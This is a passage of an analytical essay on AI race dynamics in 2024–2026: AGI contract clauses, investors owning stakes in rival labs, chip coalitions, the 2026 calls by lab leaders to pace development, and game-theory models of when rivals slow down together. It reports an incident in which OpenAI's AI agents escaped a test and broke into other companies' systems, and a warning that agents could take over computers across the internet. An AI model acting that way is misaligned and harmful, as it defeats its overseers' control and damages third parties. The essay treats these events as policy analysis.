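(1 − e^(−5h))/h years.

If the average wait for a declaration is 20 years (h = 0.05), Microsoft's expected access is 4.4 years, so it loses about 0.6 years because of the clause. If the average wait is 4 years (h = 0.25), expected access is 2.9 years and the loss is 2.1 years. Removing the clause is therefore almost four times as valuable to Microsoft with the shorter timeline, under the same contract. The difference could be larger, because the last models before AGI would probably be worth the most.

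The issue here is when OpenAI might declare AGI, which is a separate question from when it might build it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that companies claiming to have reached AGI were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Even if he thought AGI was far away, he could still worry about a partner that thought it was close and had the right to declare it.

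OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, and some of its other investors had made part of their money conditional on this change. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but GeekWire's documents show that it could veto major decisions, and a Microsoft executive testified that this covered the restructuring. In October 2025, Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. In return, it got a stake of about 27%, OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and rights to models that OpenAI might build after AGI. These terms are what one would expect if both companies took the possibility of an early AGI declaration seriously, but their public records do not show how much that possibility mattered compared with the restructuring.

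The change of April 2026 is harder to link to beliefs about when AGI would arrive. In February OpenAI and Microsoft had said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. OpenAI's stated reason was predictability. Companies might drop such a clause because they thought AGI was decades away and the clause was pointless, or because they thought AGI was near and wanted to avoid an expensive lawsuit.

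A dispute over cloud services better explains the date. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would buy a lot of capacity on Amazon's own chips, and that Microsoft had hinted it might contest the deal. The April terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's contracts may still refer to AGI, however. Press reports in February said that $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on conditions that might include a stock market listing or AGI. If so, reaching AGI would bring in money from a partner rather than cut one off, as it would have under the Microsoft contract.

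### Owning part of a rival

Amazon and Google sell their own AI models, but both invested in Anthropic. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024. Google had put in about $3 billion by early 2025 and owned about 14% of the company, without voting rights or a board seat. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. By then Microsoft was a part-owner of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which competed with each other and with Microsoft's own researchers.

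A company has less to gain or lose from competing with a rival it partly owns. If Google takes a customer worth $100 in profit from Anthropic, its 14% stake in Anthropic loses $14, so Google gains only $86. If it takes the customer from OpenAI, it keeps the whole $100.

The stake also changes the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose Anthropic leads Google by 0.3 points, everyone knows this, and each company cares only about its own profit. Without the stake, Anthropic can raise its safety level to 0.30 before Google has a reason to overtake it. With the stake, Google gets 14% of the value of an Anthropic victory, so its enmity falls from 1 to 0.86, and Anthropic can raise its safety level to 0.3/0.86, or 0.35. If Google leads instead, its safety level stays at 0.30, because Anthropic owns no part of Google.

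The investment had this modest benefit, but Anthropic also used the money to buy chips and catch up with the leaders, and a smaller lead means less safety in the same model. Investors may also demand faster sales. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati testified that Altman told her in 2022, when she was an OpenAI vice president, that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's investments coming. Google's stake in Anthropic also did not visibly slow Google's own releases. On balance, these investments probably strengthened competition among AI developers.

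A partnership can soften competition more when it restricts what a partner may do. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI softened it for a time by limiting Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman within two weeks of the October 2025 agreement, but it had done some work of its own before then. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had worried about a "massive dependency" on OpenAI and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge.

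Google's and Amazon's early investments in Anthropic had no publicly known condition about AGI. Cloud sales are enough to explain them, since Anthropic spent much of the money on computing power from the two companies. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission noted this circular pattern in January 2025 and warned that such partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive information about the developers they funded.

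Competition law has restricted these investments less than it may restrict agreements to slow down. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided it had no grounds for a full investigation of Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI after joint appeals to pace AI development, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to hold AI back. Even an agreement to share safety tests can fail. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in August 2025, but a later deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

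### Coalitions over chips

Governments have built their largest AI alliances around supply chains. American export controls on chip-making equipment would have achieved much less if China could have bought the same machines from other countries, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of some of this equipment, and their rules took effect later that year.

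The alliance was meant to help its members win, since it slowed a rival and not themselves. Unlike some of the American officials behind the alliance, the Dutch government did not mention AGI. It justified its rules as a way to prevent military uses, avoid strategic dependence and keep the country's technological lead. Members of a coalition can therefore stay together without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, as long as each has some reason to join.

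In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of everything from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. The founding declaration is about economic security and long-term prosperity, and gives no date for any AI capability. Mines and chip factories take years to build, so the partnership makes more sense for a long contest than for one that ends in 2027.

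### The safety institutes

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing advanced AI. China attended and signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. A year later, an international network of such institutes held its first meeting, with ten members including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The members planned to develop common tests and compare results. This could help developers restrain themselves by making it easier to see whether a rival's model was safe. But the network had no power to delay a model, and China was not a member.

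Concern that a breakthrough was near helped to start the AI safety institutes. The Bletchley summit took place eight months after GPT-4's release and five months after the heads of the leading laboratories warned of a risk of extinction from AI. Later changes to the institutes had more to do with politics. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States replaced "safety" in its institute's name with "standards and innovation". The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its name that December. The technical work continued under the new names. Many forecasters expected AGI sooner in early 2025 than they had in 2023, so if timelines had been the main influence, governments should have strengthened the institutes as places to plan for restraint. The Trump administration thought that too much attention to safety would cause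 the United States to lose its lead.

### Middle powers

Countries without AI companies like those in America and China could suffer from a race they have little power to influence. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should cooperate so they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

One proposal is to build a shared frontier developer, often called an "Airbus for AI" after the European aircraft maker. Cost is a serious obstacle. In 2025 the European Union planned a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, which is about 3% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. Because such a project would also take years to catch up, it is a poor plan for a government that expects automated AI research next year, though a reasonable one if the government expects AGI in the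 2040s.

Other proposals would use a coalition to restrain everyone. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, while its members banned such work elsewhere. In 2025 Miotti and other colleagues proposed that middle powers begin without the United States and China, and use trade restrictions to press them to join. A short timeline strengthens the case for this plan because some middle powers already have leverage. The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory. A short timeline also makes the plan urgent, since a superpower that had automated its research might learn to do without their supplies. But many of these countries depend on the United States for defence, and most of those with the best bargaining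 position have already joined its efforts to stay ahead of China.

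## Automated AI research and the calls to slow down, April to September 2026

Several agreements between AI developers depended on AGI, which no two partners defined in quite the same way. In 2026 developers began to talk about a more specific milestone, AI that does the work of AI researchers, and they had measurements from inside their own companies to support the idea. By September the heads of several developers were publicly saying that progress should slow down.

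### What developers thought was coming

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. Some of the flaws it found had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic first gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and had expanded access to about 150 by June.

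Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws, though not itself AI research, changed what people were prepared to believe about later models. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled that AI had looked mundane to anyone who considered only what it could do at the time, so most policymakers had seen no reason to act. He thought Mythos Preview had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now mattered to national strategy, and he expected biological risks and AI that acts against its makers' wishes to follow.

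On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report in which Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors. In early May, Clark had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 60%. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

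These figures show less about the speed of research than they seem to. Suppose that programming takes half of a researcher's time and that AI makes it eight times faster. The same research then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 times as long, so it speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. If AI did all the programming instantly, the factor would be only 2, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Research speeds up much more than this only when AI takes over those jobs too.

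The report also included a figure from METR, which measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the report, gives this length as about four minutes for models of March 2024 and 12 hours for recent ones, doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, it would reach a working month of 160 hours in 15 months. A system that can work alone for a month could plausibly run a small research project, although somebody would still need to check its work if it failed half the time. This helps to explain why developers began to talk about dates within two years.

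Critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The AI specialist Gary Marcus objected that faster programming tools under human supervision are very different from AI that improves itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, called the tools helpful but not a major advance. These are good objections to the claim that recursive self-improvement had begun, but Anthropic wrote in June that it had not. They are less convincing against the claim that AI was speeding up research, a claim that METR's October assessment of the company supported.

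### From an option to pause to a request for tools

In June, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that safety research and society could keep up, but it did not ask anyone to stop. A pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would need a credible way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic's rough model was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites.

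Anthropic had dropped its own unconditional promise to pause four months before the June proposal. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. The same argument supports both decisions, since a company that thinks a lone pause is useless has good reason to want a joint one. The proposal also required Anthropic to do nothing until its rivals agreed. Five days after making it, the company released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

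In an essay that month, Amodei called for laws rather than a slowdown. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted qualified outsiders to run compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that failed. He thought AI might soon need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear material than those for aircraft, but he did not want to go that far yet.

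OpenAI was more sceptical at first. Sam Altman had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". In a policy paper published on 2 June, OpenAI reported only preliminary signs of recursive self-improvement and argued that elected governments should decide how fast AI develops. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. Altman later said on a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

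Employees of several companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), dated July. Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

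The 2026 statement was much easier to sign than the 2023 pause letter because signatories did not promise to slow down. It could still make cooperation more likely. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In Askell and colleagues' model, a company's willingness to cooperate depends on how likely it thinks its rivals are to cooperate. A chief scientist's signature is some evidence that a rival would, but the evidence is limited because chief scientists do not usually make the final decision about when their companies release models.

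### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Congressional elections were seven weeks away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called for developers to slow down.

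He gave two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. The other was OpenAI's July incident. He worried that in six to twelve months a group of equally badly behaved but more capable AI agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

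He also said he had always judged a pause by what people would do with the extra time, which was why he had seen little sense in one in 2023. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought another year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

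On this argument, the value of a delay depends on how much researchers can learn during it, so the best time to slow down is shortly before the danger arrives. This fits Amodei's view in July 2023 that the existential risks had not yet arrived. But governments could also have used extra time in 2023 to start building the monitoring tools that the world still lacked in July 2026, and they did not need dangerous models to do it.

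Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
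3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast.

Three of his rivals responded in public within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives their words.

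| Who | Response | What he endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI | "Dario is right" | The essay in general |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | The need for pacing |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "the direction is correct" | The general direction, with details still to work out |

None of them promised in these messages to admit evaluators or to delay a model. Musk's support still surprised many observers, although he had signed the 2023 pause letter. In June Giansiracusa had said there was no chance of a slowdown, partly because Musk would never agree to one. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public that year, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A company gives up more by postponing a share sale than by sending a message of support, but it can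 have other reasons to postpone.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed the idea. Two days before the essay appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing down. Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips, so it had more to lose from a slowdown than a developer that could keep selling its existing models.

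Expectations about automated research seem to have mattered, because Anthropic and many scientists at its competitors had raised the issue before Coxon resigned and before Congress became interested. The decision to speak on 12 September is harder to explain by expectations alone, since executives who feared a harsh law had an obvious reason to propose a milder one first.

### Protecting the leaders

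David Sacks, an investor who had left his post as White House AI adviser, had long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hold back its competitors. On the night of 12 September he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

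How much a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its design. A ceiling on capability, like the one in the 2023 letter, lets everyone else catch up with the leader. A limit on the speed of progress, as in Amodei's second step, keeps the gaps between companies roughly as they are if it applies to everyone equally. Anthropic was ahead in September 2026, so it would gain from such a limit. Preserving its lead may also improve safety, since a secure leader in *Racing to the Precipice* can take more precautions than one with a rival close behind.

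The legislation that Amodei proposed in June would probably hurt small companies less than critics feared, because it would require tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and few start-ups can afford to train such models. A company just rich enough to reach the threshold would have more reason to complain, since it would have to pay for the tests out of much smaller revenues than the largest developers have.

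In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei means what he writes, but he objects to letting companies supervise themselves. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them.

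Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models. His point about independence is better. Evaluators who depend on a company for access cannot easily refuse conditions such as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment, but a legal right of access would let them refuse.

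### Timing before a share sale

Anthropic filed confidentially for a public share sale on 1 June, days after investors valued it at $965 billion. Three days later, it called for an option to pause. The Fudan analysis points out that the figures a company uses to warn how quickly its AI is improving can also show investors how good that AI is. Karpf notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

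Such a warning can also hurt a share sale. It invites regulation, and investors who take a slowdown seriously should expect lower sales for a while. Anthropic had accepted commercial losses before. In early 2026 it refused to drop its contractual ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company estimated that the dispute would cut its revenue that year by billions of dollars. Fudan's analysis treats the refusal as part of the same effort to build a brand, which may be true, though the expected loss of revenue would make that effort expensive.

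Anthropic stood to gain from both the call in June and the essay in September, so neither is conclusive evidence of its motives. What it did with its own models later in the year is better evidence.

### Competition law

Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may break American competition law, because customers lose the benefits of rivalry. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own rules for safety talks, to apply until Washington provides real leadership. The four consumers who sued after the joint appeals claimed that the companies had already made an illegal agreement.

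The law is a bigger obstacle to some parts of Amodei's plan than to others. Any company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without coordinating with rivals. Sharing information about accidents is easier to defend legally than agreeing on a maximum speed, but a maximum speed would do the most to stop a race. The safest solution is a statute, because a company that slows down to obey the law has not conspired with anyone. Without a statute or exemption, it is hard to know whether the companies would agree on a limit if they were allowed to, since legal risk gives each of them an acceptable reason not to try.

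### The argument about China

Sacks and others argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, as did Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei partly agreed. He wrote that democracies could slow down by no more than American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead and endanger national security.

The best Chinese models were about seven months behind in August. If Chinese developers kept to their normal speed, American developers could gain only about seven months for safety work before losing their lead, however mild the slowdown. At half their normal speed, the Americans would make seven months' worth of progress in the 14 months China took to draw level, a gain of seven months. At three-quarters of normal speed, China would take 28 months to catch up, and the gain would again be seven months.

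Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. On these figures, American companies cannot get that by themselves, so his plan requires either an agreement with China or a longer lead. Stricter export controls, which he had argued for since at least 2025, might lengthen the lead. The calculation may be too pessimistic, though, because it assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down. If the Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, they would slow down too.

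Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but doubts that a small Chinese lead would be a disaster. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, given that factories, energy, alliances and skilled people also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. His argument is strongest for a lead of a few months in ordinary capabilities, and weaker if automated research lets the leader pull steadily further ahead, as Amodei thought was beginning to happen.

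### Chinese responses

Fudan University's analysis, published on 17 June, is a detailed Chinese response to Anthropic's first call. It reflects the views of scholars in Shanghai, not an official position. The analysts doubted Anthropic's motives and noted that the company had not clearly committed to slowing its own work. They also recognised that any pause would need both the United States and China to take part.

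The analysts' main practical objection was that a slowdown would be hard to verify. Inspectors can see missile silos, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and outsiders cannot easily detect a better algorithm. New models also appear every few weeks or months, so the technology could go through several generations before negotiators finished a treaty. The analysts added that the US Defense Department had agreed in May to use AI from eight technology companies on its classified networks, which would make leading developers' work harder to monitor. The Chinese government might reasonably ask how it could check an American promise to slow down if some of the work was secret.

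The analysts also argued, less persuasively, that a pause could never cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. Frontier models need enormous numbers of chips, and the cost had already driven companies such as Inflection and Adept out of the competition. An agreement covering the largest data centres could slow frontier development without reaching every laboratory, at least until someone found a much cheaper way to train the best models.

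Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of second thoughts, though this is an American journalist's impression. Chinese officials had other reasons not to join an appeal that began in the United States. Amodei had described Chinese success as a danger in his essay, and his company supported the controls that kept the best chips out of China. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, but to share and govern AI rather than slow it.

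### The White House accord

President Trump was not persuaded by the calls for a slowdown and said in September that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns about AI. His government had already shown that it could hold back models. Parekh says that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord after a lunch at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the meeting. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump calling the agreement "almost like a constitution". The accord was only "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty under its terms.

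The companies promised four layers of oversight for their most advanced models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. Some of the audits will be independent, and the companies also agreed to guard against AI entering systems without authorization, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

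The accord covers part of the first step of Amodei's plan. An independent audit gives outsiders some access, but it need not give them the continuing, employee-like access that he wanted. The second step was meant to limit how fast a company may improve its models, and none of the accord's layers does that. The agreement is between an American president and American companies, so it also could not bind Chinese developers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". At the same event Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres.

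The companies had asked for government help to slow down together, but in the accord they only promised to check their own work. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which could make it stricter, and even a voluntary audit might reveal something that a company would rather hide. However, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

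Trump's public position on China was mainly about winning. He posted repeatedly on the subject in the week after Amodei's essay, and Leavy praised him for it. But by November his government had begun the dialogue on AI risks that Bessent described. The two countries had reached a narrow agreement before, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement didn't require either side to change its plans, whereas a joint limit on automated AI research would require each to give up something it wanted and let the other check that it had.

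## Models of when rivals would slow down together, 2026

The companies that endorsed pacing in September 2026 could not be sure that their rivals would keep to it. Several economists and game theorists studied this problem that year. They assumed that companies want profit and states want to come out ahead, and modeled when these motives alone would make rivals slow down.

### Why more competitors raise the risk

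In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", an existential catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

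If a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, cutting corners on safety is more worthwhile when it has more rivals. With one equal rival, spending 10% more on speed raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%, about a twentieth more than before. With four equal rivals, it raises the chance from 20% to 21.6%, about a twelfth more. The firm's own neglect of safety does harm only if it wins, so relative to its chance of winning, the expected harm from that neglect is the same in both cases.

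When there are enough firms, they race even though each would prefer that nobody built AGI. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, that doom costs everyone 100, and that the chance of doom is 60% whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, but a firm that loses to a rival expects −60, so winning is still better by 40. Dziuda explains in an article by her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In this example, even the winner expects to be worse off with AGI once the risk of doom passes 50%. Because the risk rises with the number of firms, there is a critical number above which firms compete for something they expect to be harmful.

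This could explain why some executives ask for regulation while they invest billions in AI, since a rule that slows everyone can leave each company better off.

The critical number also determines whether limits on chips make AI safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, they use enough of the extra resources for safety that the risk of doom falls, but if there are more, the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with very few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, though this would also concentrate power over AI.

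*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that making a catastrophe larger does not deter anyone from racing. A catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, so the harm cancels out when each one decides when to deploy its AI. In the example above, if doom means a loss of 200 instead of 100, the winner's expected payoff is −80 and the loser's is −120, so winning is still better by 40.

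The cancellation assumes that a firm can't change the chance of doom by holding back. Suppose there are only two firms, and if one drops out, the other can take its time. Racing is worth −40 on average, so dropping out is better if the remaining firm would then cut the risk below 40%. If doom costs 200, dropping out is better even if the remaining firm only cuts the risk to just below 50%. In this case, a higher cost of doom does encourage firms to hold back, because holding back makes doom less likely.

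### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a hazard rate, the chance per year of a disaster given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate can grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. The firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end for both.

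In this model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing means always developing at full speed. Under pacing, a laggard develops at full speed until it catches up. A leader may go some way above the threshold, but then pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up. Firms that are both at the threshold advance with it at speed g.

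To find out when pacing is stable, take two firms that are level on the threshold, each earning 1 a year and discounting future profits at rate r. If they pace forever, they are safe and their profits grow at g(α − β), so each firm is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard rate may rise as they leave the threshold behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger in one number, the effective hazard h. It is the constant hazard rate that would give the race the same value as the changing one does. Each racing firm is therefore worth

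1/(r − (α − β) + h).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this level, pacing cannot last, because either firm can break away and get at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does.

A firm must also consider what to do if its rival races regardless. Slowing down to speed g costs it profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for a while. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so β drops out. Racing stops being a stable choice for both firms when

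h > (1 − g)α.

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 15%.

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing if each firm expects the other to race, and pacing if each expects the other to pace |
| Above 15% a year | Only pacing |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing but can still get stuck in a race. Public statements might help them even if nobody can enforce a promise, because each firm needs to know what the other expects. The threat of a permanent race is enough to keep both firms to the agreed pace.

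Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by pacing. If g is 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 2% and 6%. Patience also helps if the hazard grows during a race, since impatient firms care less about the later years, when it is highest.

A slowdown can come too late, however. If firms are already far above the threshold, their existing models remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms would lose too much growth waiting for safety to catch up. They then keep racing, even if they would have paced from a safer starting point. Cooperation also does not guarantee safety. Under some conditions, two firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying safe. The example meets these conditions if the discount rate is 12% and the hazard is a constant 6%.

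### Hidden progress

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting a firm see its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm can then secretly develop at full speed and build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails with any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is stable with any delay if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough.

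In the example, with a discount rate of 12% and a constant hazard of 6% a year above the threshold, pacing is possible only if cheating is detected within about 17 months. With a hazard of 5.5%, the limit is less than nine months. Two firms that find pacing only slightly better than racing therefore need to detect cheating quickly.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress. In the 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, learning about rivals' capabilities never lowered the risk. Its teams choose their safety level only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, so the newer model is a better guide to whether monitoring would help maintain a slowdown.

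The part of the model about hidden progress assumes that AI poses no danger until its developer releases it. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 are a counterexample. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same rate no matter how much the firms spend on it, so it can't show whether they would invest more in safety if they slowed down.

### What a month of delay is worth

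In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster developers would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers only the takeoff period, which begins once AI has automated programming. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

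The danger rises with AI's capability and with how fast it is improving, and falls as researchers learn more about safety. A delay gives them time to learn before AI reaches each new level of capability, but also prolongs the danger from models that already exist.

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. Gan defines the value of a month as how much H falls if all developers take one month longer. In the main example, when three developers each spend half of their computing power on research, the value of a month is about 0.083. The first month of joint delay would therefore cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

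A developer deciding whether to slow down by a month on its own would compare these costs and benefits:

1. It gets its payoff a month later, which costs 0.25% at an annual discount rate of 3%.
2. It becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08, so a month's delay cuts its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. The prize makes up half of everything at stake, so this costs about 2.5% of its expected payoff.
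3. It makes only its own AI safer, which brings a third of the benefit of a joint delay.

The total cost is 2.75%, so the developer accepts the delay only if a month is worth at least three times as much, or 8.25%. In general, with N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a sensitivity κ of the odds to each month of lead, and a prize that makes up a share π of the total value, the minimum is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3(0.25%) + 0.075(2)(0.5) = 8.25%.

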